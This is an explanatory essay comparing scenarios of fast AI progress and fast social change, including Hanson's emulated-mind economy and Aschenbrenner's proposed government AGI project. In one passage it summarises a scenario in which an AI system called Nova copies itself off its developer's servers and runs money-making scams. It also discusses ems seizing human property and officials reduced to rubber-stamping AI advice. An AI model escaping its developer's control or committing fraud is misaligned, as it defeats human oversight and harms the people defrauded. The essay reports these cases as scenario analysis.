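# AI scenarios in which politics, institutions and culture change as fast as the technology

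## What it means for society to keep pace with AI

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence describe how events could unfold if AI systems come to match or exceed people at most mental work. Many writers imagine very fast technical progress in a society that keeps the same kinds of government, courts and families as today. Others imagine politics, institutions and culture changing about as fast as the technology.

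Two essays by heads of AI companies clearly depict the familiar society. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that because small numbers of skilled people make these discoveries, and many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many brilliant artificial researchers could pursue them in parallel. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

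Yet in the same essay, judges remain human and use AI as an aid, and governments keep control of economic policy. Amodei adds in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". He treats society largely as a constraint, listing laws, habits and the behaviour of governments among the limits on what intelligence can do, along with the speed of experiments and the laws of physics. He doesn't keep to this picture throughout, since he also wants a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI and expects the present economic system to stop making sense in the long run. He leaves mostly open what would replace it.

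Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, struck a similar balance in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. His title borrows a word that the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularize in 2005 (Fortune, 2026). Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. He writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other important ways the decade will be wildly different from any earlier time. He also says that whole classes of jobs will go. He thinks society probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once, but that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades. This is an odd pairing of speeds, because at a decade of research per year, thirty years of gradual social change would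 coincide with 300 years' worth of research at the old rate.

Other authors describe society changing along with AI. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains, many of them living much faster than people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work. In *AI 2027*, a race between the United States and China forces political decisions within months. In Plan A, governments agree to slow AI development down. Writers on gradual disempowerment describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state without any seizure of power. Jedlička places the upheaval earlier than the others do, when people only expect AI to cross some threshold. "AI as Normal Technology" disagrees with all of them and argues that institutions set the pace for the technology.

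### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, though writers set the threshold differently. Amodei dislikes the term and writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be much more capable than a machine that can do an ordinary office job, which some people would already call AGI.

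Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials plan, illustrates the gap between this and human-level AI. AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030 in its middle trajectory, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in its fastest. The office judged in June 2026 that AI systems already surpassed experts in certain domains, so progress between these levels is likely to be uneven.

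An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. This loop has already begun in a weak form. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that leading developers use their own models to debug code, design experiments and adjust other models. Better models then speed up the next round of research. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how the time between improvements changes. If the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder or researchers have to wait for chips, ten doublings take about 26 years.

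Amodei leans toward the moderate side of this disagreement. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but less than many people imagine, because extra intelligence runs into limits that intelligence alone can't remove. The disagreement matters a great deal for whether politics can keep up. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law may manage well enough in the 26-year case, but in the two-year case it would vote only once the changes were over.

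### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a dated or ordered story of how events could unfold, written to be internally consistent. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely something is. Readers can score a forecast once its date has passed, but they have to judge a scenario by whether each step follows from the one before and whether the people in it behave as people in their position would. Some authors also offer their scenario as a forecast, in which case both tests apply.

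Avin (2024) argues that expert predictions tend to fare badly because experts have biases and partial views, and because trends change direction or feed back on themselves in ways nobody noticed. He sees more promise in workshops, scenarios and role-plays, provided they are realistic and draw on data. But each step added to a scenario makes it more vivid and less probable. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole has a chance of about 11 percent.

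One way to handle this is to write several scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five, each with two endings, arranged by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In the slowest, progress plateaus. In the other four, a few companies dominate the market, governments cooperate after a frightening incident, the United States and China enter an arms race, or AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

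The Centre for Future Generations also published an account of how its team developed these scenarios. The researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the scenarios with the help of 20 outside experts. For example, they dropped an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority if it could not speed up its own development.

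The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. Readers can't infer likelihoods from the number of scenarios with a given outcome either, because the team left some plausible futures out. It omitted those in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, makes the bolder claim that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", on the grounds that wide use of existing AI would already change work and culture. But the team was looking for futures in which policymakers face hard choices, so it would not find many quiet ones.

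The factors a scenario writer holds fixed matter as much as the ones that change. The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. That is sensible for its readers, but it means the scenarios can't show how quickly the British state would react. Public opinion also has a modest place in the European study. The team treated a public backlash as something that makes an international agreement more likely, and job loss as a result of capable AI, and kept both out of the nine core factors.

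### Decisions, institutions and culture

The speed of social change should be judged separately for decisions, institutions and culture. A decision is a single act by someone with the authority or force to carry it out, such as an order, a seizure or a treaty. Institutions are the standing arrangements that determine who holds power and under what rules. Culture consists of people's beliefs, habits and attachments, including what they trust and what they refuse to give up.

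The COVID-19 vaccines show that politics, institutions and culture can change at very different speeds. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks that about two months would have been enough. But the agencies kept much the same rules for other drugs, and many people refused the vaccine. Amodei worries that people will turn down the benefits of AI in the same way, though he also thinks that most people eventually adopt a useful technology when the choice is theirs alone. He says the technologies that stay blocked permanently are ones like nuclear power, where the choice is collective. If he is right, culture is not always the slowest to change, and a government that approves one technology quickly can hold up another for half a century.

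In the European study's cooperation scenario, politics changes fastest, culture more slowly, and institutions slowest. An AI system called Nova copies itself off its developer's servers in late 2027 and starts running scams to make money. Within weeks AI safety reaches the top of diplomatic agendas, and the US president asks American companies to pause further releases. By early 2029 refusing to use AI, once the choice of a small movement, has become a way of life for millions. Governments start planning an international inspection agency in early 2028, but even in the happier of the two endings they sign a treaty only around 2031, and they hand enforcement to the existing nuclear watchdog because there is no time to build a new body. These speeds are guesses, but their order seems about right, since a president can call for a pause in a single speech, while an inspection regime can't start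 without inspectors.

### Fast change and competent change

Society keeps pace with AI when politics, institutions or culture change on a timescale of the same order as AI capabilities. "Of the same order" is deliberately loose. If AI systems make in one year the progress that used to take ten, a new constitutional arrangement that takes two or three years still counts, but one that takes a generation does not. Altman's social contract, revised bit by bit over decades, would be too slow if research speeds up as he hopes. A president who takes over an AI company in an afternoon meets the definition, at least in the speed of decisions.

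Quick responses in these scenarios are often bad ones, so keeping pace doesn't guarantee that the change does any good. In the take-off scenario, governments around the world launch retraining programmes in 2028, soon after capable AI agents reach the market, then realize that AI might take over many of the new jobs within a year too. In one ending of the plateau scenario, a group of researchers strips the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use it. By the middle of 2028, the US, the EU and China have hastily passed matching laws against publishing such models. Half a year is unusually fast for three legislatures, but the laws can't remove the copies already on the internet.

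Institutions can also change quickly while their formal structure stays the same. In the take-off scenario, people still hold the leading posts in 2030, but their work consists of approving what the AI recommends. A year earlier, they still overruled it when they thought they knew better, but most of them have since learned that it is nearly always right. An observer who looked only at job titles and organization charts would see a familiar society, much like the one in Altman's essay, and would miss that the people in charge had stopped making decisions within about a year.

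## Hanson's economy of emulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson asks what would happen if software copies of human brains became cheap. He calls such a copy an em, short for brain emulation. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model with the same connections, and run it. The em would have that person's memories, skills and habits, and could work in a virtual office or through a robot body. Hanson takes this technology as given and applies standard economics and social science to almost everything else, including how ems would cool their cities and what they would swear about.

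Ems need three technologies: cheap and powerful computers, brain scanners, and models of how each kind of brain cell responds to the signals it receives. The transition depends on which one arrives last. If computers come last, people can see ems coming as hardware prices fall, and the change starts broadly. If cell models come last, it starts narrowly and takes people by surprise.

Hanson also assumes that brains stay hard to understand. Engineers can copy an em or run it at a different speed, but they can make only limited changes to its mind. He expects ordinary AI, meaning AI not copied from brains, to be less than halfway to human ability when ems appear. Without these assumptions, the workers in his economy would soon stop being recognizably human or lose their jobs to ordinary AI.

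### Wages, copies and clans

Instead of finding a thousand programmers, a firm could find one very good one and copy her a thousand times as ems, as Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another, and each new copy pushes wages down a little. Wages stop falling near the cost of renting, powering and cooling the hardware. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will come within about a factor of four of that cost once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks.

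A factor of four covers very different living standards. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* distinguishes wages 50 percent above subsistence from wages 1 percent above it. In a comment below the review, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10 percent is typical. Even poor ems needn't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend what leisure they have in beautiful virtual places. Governments could keep wages up by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

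Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most em work. They start at the beginning of the working day and end or retire when it is over. Many of their tasks last about an hour. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's end as something they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. Many people today would refuse to live like this, but employers need only a few willing people to copy.

All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Clans take over much of what families, banks and parties do now. They borrow together, answer for each other's debts and negotiate over pay. Strong rulers become more practical, because a leader can run faster than everyone else and put copies of himself in positions of trust. Giving every em one vote works badly, presumably because anyone with spare hardware could create more voters. Hanson thinks votes weighted by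 speed could work but would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects cities to use decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of each policy before the government chooses one.

Alexander is wary of Hanson's prediction that ems would adopt prediction markets, which Hanson had already promoted for decades. He calls it dangerous to assume that competition leads societies to the best institutions, and cites as a cautionary example John Watkins, who in 1900 expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. But ems could keep pace with their economy even if their institutions were no better than ours, so long as those institutions ran faster.

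Culture in Hanson's scenario changes mainly because the population changes. Hanson thinks that people drift back toward the values of foragers, such as leisure and sharing, as they grow rich, and that poverty would return ems to the values of farmers, such as hard work, honour and religion. Employers would also choose to copy people who already live by those farmer values. A change in attitudes that might take generations of argument among humans would therefore require only a decision to copy different people.

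### An economy that doubles in a month

Hanson's estimate of growth comes partly from a much older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the model he prefers, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy is heading toward a doubling every 6.3 years. (The world economy now doubles about every 15 years because, in this model, industrialization is unfinished.) The farming economy therefore grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy is heading toward growth about 140 times faster than farming's. If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, its economy will double every one to three weeks.

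This inference rests on only two jumps between human economies, plus one that Hanson adds from the evolution of animal brains, though he admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. It also depends on the choice of curve, since a simpler model in the same paper fits the data only slightly worse but puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The early figures are also rough guesses. One participant in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data so bad that fancy mathematics might give no more insight than verbal debate.

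Hanson's other argument starts from his estimate that machine shops and factories can make machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. Today's economy can't double that quickly, because new machines need workers, and people take about two decades to raise and train. Ems remove this limit, since factories can make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make anything else. Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, and expects the whole era to last a year or two.

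### Eighty-three years between doublings

Hanson's typical em runs 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it lives through about 83 subjective years in a calendar month. If the economy doubles every month, this em sees growth of about 0.8 percent per subjective year. People today, in an economy that doubles every 15 years, see growth of 4.7 percent per year, which is more than five times as fast.

The result depends on both the em's speed and the doubling time:

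| Speed compared with a person | Subjective time per doubling, if the economy doubles monthly | The same, if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a biological human) | 1 month | 1 week |
| 10 | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 830 years | 190 years |

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand at human speed. Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that ems would still usually run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that their early training stays useful. Slower ems would see their jobs change mid-career, so the economy would reward workers for running fast enough that it seems stable to them.

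Em institutions also benefit from the ems' speed. A parliament of typical ems that debates a law for two subjective years passes it in about 17.5 hours of calendar time. If a human parliament took two calendar years, the economy would double 24 times in the meantime, and the em era would probably be over.

Physical processes don't speed up with the minds. Because signals take time to travel, typical ems have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. To an em, an hour's flight would feel like about six weeks, and a month of construction would feel like 83 years. Partly for these reasons, Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and rarely travel by conventional means. A court or a stock exchange could keep up with such a society much more easily than a road-building agency could.

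### What happens to ordinary humans

Humans can't earn wages in this economy, but they start out owning all of it. Hanson expects their share of total wealth to shrink while their own wealth grows quickly, so that they live like comfortable retirees. He advises readers to replace their reliance on wages with other assets before the ems arrive. Anyone who didn't would depend on others' generosity. People in general would also lose whatever influence they have from being needed as workers.

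Human governments don't speed up or change much while the important decisions move to ems, so this is a clear case of replacement. But humans would still have to manage the start of the transition. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the change to a new kind of growth to take place within five years. That gives a human legislature one or two elections in which to decide who may copy an em, what an em may own, and whose courts it answers to. The ems' speed wouldn't help at this stage, because they wouldn't be running anything yet.

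### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, disputed Hanson's predicted growth rate on Econlib (2016). He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would limit growth, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources, and tasks that ems do badly and leave to slow humans. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that odds of one in a million would be generous even if ems existed.

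One in a million seems far too confident, since growth has sped up enormously before. But Caplan is right that the evidence for a doubling time of one month is thin. The slower growth his objection implies would make it easier for ems to keep pace. If the economy took a year to double instead of a month, a typical em would live 1,000 years between doublings and could probably run much slower without falling behind. Bottlenecks are therefore more a reason to doubt the size and strangeness of Hanson's world than to doubt that its governments could cope.

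Caplan's argument about peace is harder to answer. He calculates that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the yearly chance is around 40 percent, because so many generations pass in a calendar year. His figure requires about 100 generations a year, so at 1,000 times human speed each would last only ten subjective years. With generations of 30 years, the risk is about 15 percent in one year and 28 percent in two, which is still alarming for people who expected a quiet retirement.

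Hanson hopes that ems will leave humans alone because both rely on the same legal and financial systems, and because attacking one group of owners would unsettle the rest. Retired ems would have similar interests to humans. Alexander describes an em that can't afford to run at full speed, slows down a thousandfold, and lives indefinitely on the interest from ten dollars. But Hanson calls peace only "a reasonable hope", and he doesn't dispute the arithmetic in his reply to Caplan. The speed that lets em institutions keep up with the technology also means that any settlement with humans would have to last 1,000 or 2,000 subjective years. It is hard to think of a human legal order that has protected a rich and idle minority for that long.

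The two men also disagree about how bad a breakdown would be. When Caplan asked him to rate possible futures from 0 to 10, Hanson gave 2 to a world that never develops AI and 5 to one that reaches the em era. If biological humans died out a year later, he would lower the score to 4.9. Caplan was appalled, but Hanson protested in a comment on the Econlib post that a tenth of a point is a huge loss when the future as a whole is worth so much.

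### Are the ems too human?

Alexander thinks Hanson's scenario isn't weird enough. He compares it with Star Wars, which still has human fighter pilots because audiences want to watch people. Hanson's ems fall in love and go on holiday, but Alexander expects employers to alter them until they do neither. Researchers could test a change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong, so he thinks they would soon find the software equivalent of a stimulant without side effects. Someone who controlled an em's sense of reward could make it want nothing except its current task. Alexander sees this eventually leading to an economy in which companies trade with each other and nobody enjoys any of it.

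Caplan thinks employers wouldn't need to alter anyone, because they could copy humble workaholics who have almost no private life. Much of what Hanson writes about em romance and religion would then be wrong. Caplan also thinks such docile ems wouldn't threaten humans, so the gruesome ending doesn't worry him in practice.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human traits are more useful than they look. He says that workers who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice problems nobody asked them to look for, and love and office politics help people work together. He adds that Alexander, who wrote a 9,000-word review on top of a demanding job, is just the kind of person ems would want to copy unchanged.

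This is a good answer for a while. Evolution built these traits together, and engineers who don't understand the brain would break other things by removing one. But Hanson defends it only for the early em era, which might last a few months by the calendar but centuries for the ems. If small improvements accumulated over that time, human psychology would become a poor guide to how ems behave. Their society might still change as fast as its technology, but we would have much less reason to expect marriages, parliaments or anything else people would recognize.

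Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, is more sympathetic. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he treats the book as one detailed example from the middle of a range of possible futures. He quotes Hanson's estimate that the chance of events matching the scenario exactly is less than one in a thousand, but that the analysis has at least a 30 percent chance of usefully informing what happens if the key assumptions hold, and at least a 10 percent chance whether they hold or not. Sandberg thinks Hanson should have done more to show that emulation is possible, but he considers the economics most important. He calls labour that can be copied "economic plutonium", and thinks it would transform growth whether it came from ems or from other AI.

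### Brain emulation and ordinary AI

Human brain emulation is still a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, which have around 140,000 neurons. In mice, the largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. The largest human map is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

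A wiring map also doesn't show how the cells behave. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, even in a worm with about 300 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to remain severely limited in mammals, so researchers will have to learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which they can't yet do reliably. Computers are closer to ready. Large clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. If this pattern holds, cell models could well be the last of Hanson's three technologies to arrive, and in that case he expects a surprise.

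Whole-brain models of the fly can already predict some of the neural activity behind feeding and grooming. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes one such model, which had simple neurons and no body. The model's first author has since joined Eon Systems, which aims to emulate humans. But to be worth hiring, an em would need to keep what its original had learned. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static scan of a brain. Nobody has won it.

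The cost of mapping neurons is falling faster than researchers are overcoming these obstacles. Mapping and checking one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. A large government could afford that, but it would get only a map of one brain, not a working mind.

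Ordinary AI has moved much faster than Hanson expected. After finishing the book, he argued on Overcoming Bias that at past rates AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. If ems arrived halfway through that period, the economy would double about ten more times before AI reached human level, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. Some critics replied that a million em researchers running a million times faster than people could do the remaining work in a fraction of a second. Hanson answered that so many fast ems would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, and that research progress seems to grow with about the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times faster.

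These are sensible reasons to doubt that the em era would end within hours, but they don't help predict which technology will come first. Alexander had objected in 2016 that AI researchers in surveys expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology, as they did with aircraft and birds. By 2026 AI had surpassed experts in some domains, while emulation had got only as far as simplified flies. A reader commented under Hanson's post that it has aged badly, which seems right.

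Hanson later put less emphasis on a one-month doubling time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting, if past trends continue, a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Sandberg's point about copyable labour doesn't depend on ems, and the fast-running AI researchers in *AI 2027* play a similar role to ems. At the speeds Amodei expects of powerful AI, a one-month doubling would give each AI time for between ten months and about eight years of work at human speed. But ems would bring human habits of government, and AI built in some other way might not. If such systems do the work while people keep the authority, people still have to read, argue and vote at human speed.

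## Aschenbrenner's government AGI project

Even at human speed, a government can act faster if fewer people make its decisions. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the United States to narrow its decision-making in this way. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, his 165-page essay series from June 2024, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Once AGI exists, he expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to do AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

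In *IV. The Project*, the fourth part of the series, Aschenbrenner forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 and calls it the Project. He argues that the government should take charge, but says his main claim is only that it will.

### From alarm to a secure site

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to AI much as it responded to Covid in March 2020, late and crudely but on an enormous scale. In late February that year, he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 percent of GDP.

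In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Scientists, executives and officials slowly come to agree that AGI is close. An AI system does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs may add to the alarm. By 2026 or 2027, people in Washington are scared and start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. Between late 2026 and 2028, as AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built in record time. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

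Aschenbrenner uses the original Manhattan Project partly as a warning about delay. In 1939 Einstein sent the president a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but not much happened. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941.

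In both analogies, the government eventually acted, so they can't show how often it fails to act. It was also under unusual pressure each time. The coronavirus killed people whether or not officials took it seriously, and by the end of 1941 the United States was at war. An AI emergency that killed nobody would give Congress much less reason to hurry.

### What the state would own and control

Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of AI companies or projects. In soft nationalization, the state gains more and more control over them through contracts, security rules, equity stakes or emergency powers, without owning them outright. Aschenbrenner thinks full nationalization could happen, but he mostly expects the soft kind, which he describes as "a more suave orchestration". The labs would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Cloud providers, AI labs and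 the government might set up a joint venture, and the labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He compares the merger to the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

He points out that this allows companies more than is usual for weapons of mass destruction, since they make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He also expects civilian uses to return to the market after the dangerous early period, much as Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

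*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post on his career, calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history and contrasts it with his professed faith in the private sector. The post exaggerates how much the state would own but is more accurate about how much it would control. Under the Project, researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Officials would guard the data centres and decide when a training run was too risky. Shareholders of a participating company would keep their profits but lose most other rights of ownership.

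### Why he trusts the chain of command

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, nobody should want a chief executive to command it. He thinks the head of a private lab could plausibly use it to overthrow the US government, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal. He doesn't trust the labs' own safeguards, because he says their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". This presumably refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

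Aschenbrenner says the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. Courts, elections, laws and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries, and he would rather rely on them than on anything a lab has invented. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, who thought long-lasting institutions deserve more trust than new designs. He doesn't want to copy the secrecy of the 1940s, when Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

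Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Suppose safety tests on the newest system give ambiguous results, and researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. Somebody has to decide within days, on poor evidence, whether to delay, and he compares this to fighting a war.

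### How a threat moves the decision

The mechanism Aschenbrenner describes could work even if his dates are wrong. Officials come to see a technology as a threat to national security, where a president can do the most without anyone else's approval. The executive branch can already sign contracts, classify research, vet staff and exclude suppliers. A small group can therefore act immediately, and companies that need the government as a customer or protector have good reasons to cooperate.

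Congress matters mainly because the Project would cost trillions. It would only have to approve what the executive asks for, as it did in the spring of 2020, and could do so without deliberating any better than it does now. The general public would have even less to do. Hanson's em parliaments keep up with the technology because their members think a thousand times faster than humans, whereas the Project would keep up by bypassing most of the people who normally take part in a decision.

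Whether the government takes over the labs depends on what officials believe. They may do so if they think superintelligence is two years away, even if it is really twenty years away. However capable AI becomes, they won't do so unless they believe superintelligence is near and think the state would handle it better.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the existing power that comes up most often. It lets the president direct private production for national defence. The government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate scarce supplies, pay firms to expand their capacity, and demand information from industry. Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that President Biden's administration relied on the act to make AI developers report the results of safety tests.

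Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defence. During the pandemic, the first Trump administration used it to get General Motors to make ventilators. In June 2026, Trump invoked it again, this time for munitions.

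The act would help the Project but would not be enough on its own. A president could probably order a cloud company to run the government's training jobs first, or make a chipmaker fill military orders before commercial ones. The act can also protect companies from antitrust suits over some agreements they make at the government's request, which would help labs that wanted to cooperate.

But the DPA gives the president no power to take a company's shares, merge two labs, or make a researcher move to a secret site. The original act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

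An order to supply an AI model without its usual restrictions would be a harder case. The rules for priority orders let a firm decline to supply something it doesn't sell, and lawyers could argue for months about whether an unrestricted model is a new product or the existing one with a few settings changed. The government would need either willing companies or a new law to create the joint venture that Aschenbrenner describes.

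### Is the timeline wrong?

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, 2024), Kannegieter disputes Aschenbrenner's 2027 timeline for AGI. He argues that Aschenbrenner takes on faith, among other things, that language models can reason, that developers won't run out of good training data, and that researchers will stop models from making things up. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that work like their own would be automated by about 2060. He also points to the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best model then scored 43 percent and people averaged 84.

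Much of this evidence is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 percent on the original ARC test. The obstacle that Kannegieter thought especially telling is therefore gone, though a high score on puzzles doesn't prove that AGI will arrive in 2027.

His warning about hype has held up better. He writes that leaders who believe the nation's survival depends on winning a race within three years can justify almost anything to themselves, and he compares this to the red scares and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. He also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. If AGI is a decade away, taking over the labs or shutting out foreign researchers could stifle the work that would make it safe.

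Aschenbrenner thinks delay is the greater danger. If the government is going to step in anyway, he wants it to have a couple of years to secure the labs and train its officials before the intelligence explosion begins. The two men are weighing different risks, since moving too early could needlessly damage research for years and moving too late would mean the model had already been stolen. Aschenbrenner's preference makes sense only if one shares most of his confidence about the dates.

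### Would the government be competent?

Aschenbrenner calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional", expects the government to be late and clumsy, and says he isn't confident that it would manage the safety problems well. But he argues that startups racing each other for profit would be worse.

That comparison leaves out private labs under strict inspection by an agency that can stop a dangerous training run. Aschenbrenner would say inspectors couldn't keep up. But the officials in charge of the Project would face the same problem, because they would depend on the same few hundred researchers to tell them what the systems were doing. Moving those researchers to a secure site wouldn't make their superiors better judges of an ambiguous safety test. The Project would also end the commercial race between American labs, which could make a three-month delay easier to accept. This seems a better argument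 for it than any special competence in government.

### Who would check the Project?

One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes undermines his trust in the chain of command. He says that a chief executive wouldn't need the lab's employees to stage a coup, because AI would by then have automated most of their work. The same would be true of a president and the military. Generals can stop an illegal order by refusing it only while the president needs them to carry it out. Aschenbrenner relies on this safeguard, but it could disappear quite early, since he also wants the government to reshape its armed forces around superintelligence within a few years.

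Senate confirmation would give legislators a say in who runs the Project, but little influence over what those people do afterwards. Courts could still rule against the Project's leaders, though judges usually defer to the executive on national security. And if a decade of progress takes a year, a six-month case would span about five years of progress at the old rate.

### Would allies go along?

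Aschenbrenner wants democracies to develop superintelligence together, including Britain, where Google's DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He would also offer a wider group of countries, including some that aren't democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

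These offers depend on American promises, and the Quebec Agreement isn't an encouraging precedent. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain then built its own bomb. Aschenbrenner argues that a coalition would provide checks and balances. This is plausible while the Project still needs foreign chips and scientists, but its partners would have much less to bargain with once the Project had superintelligence.

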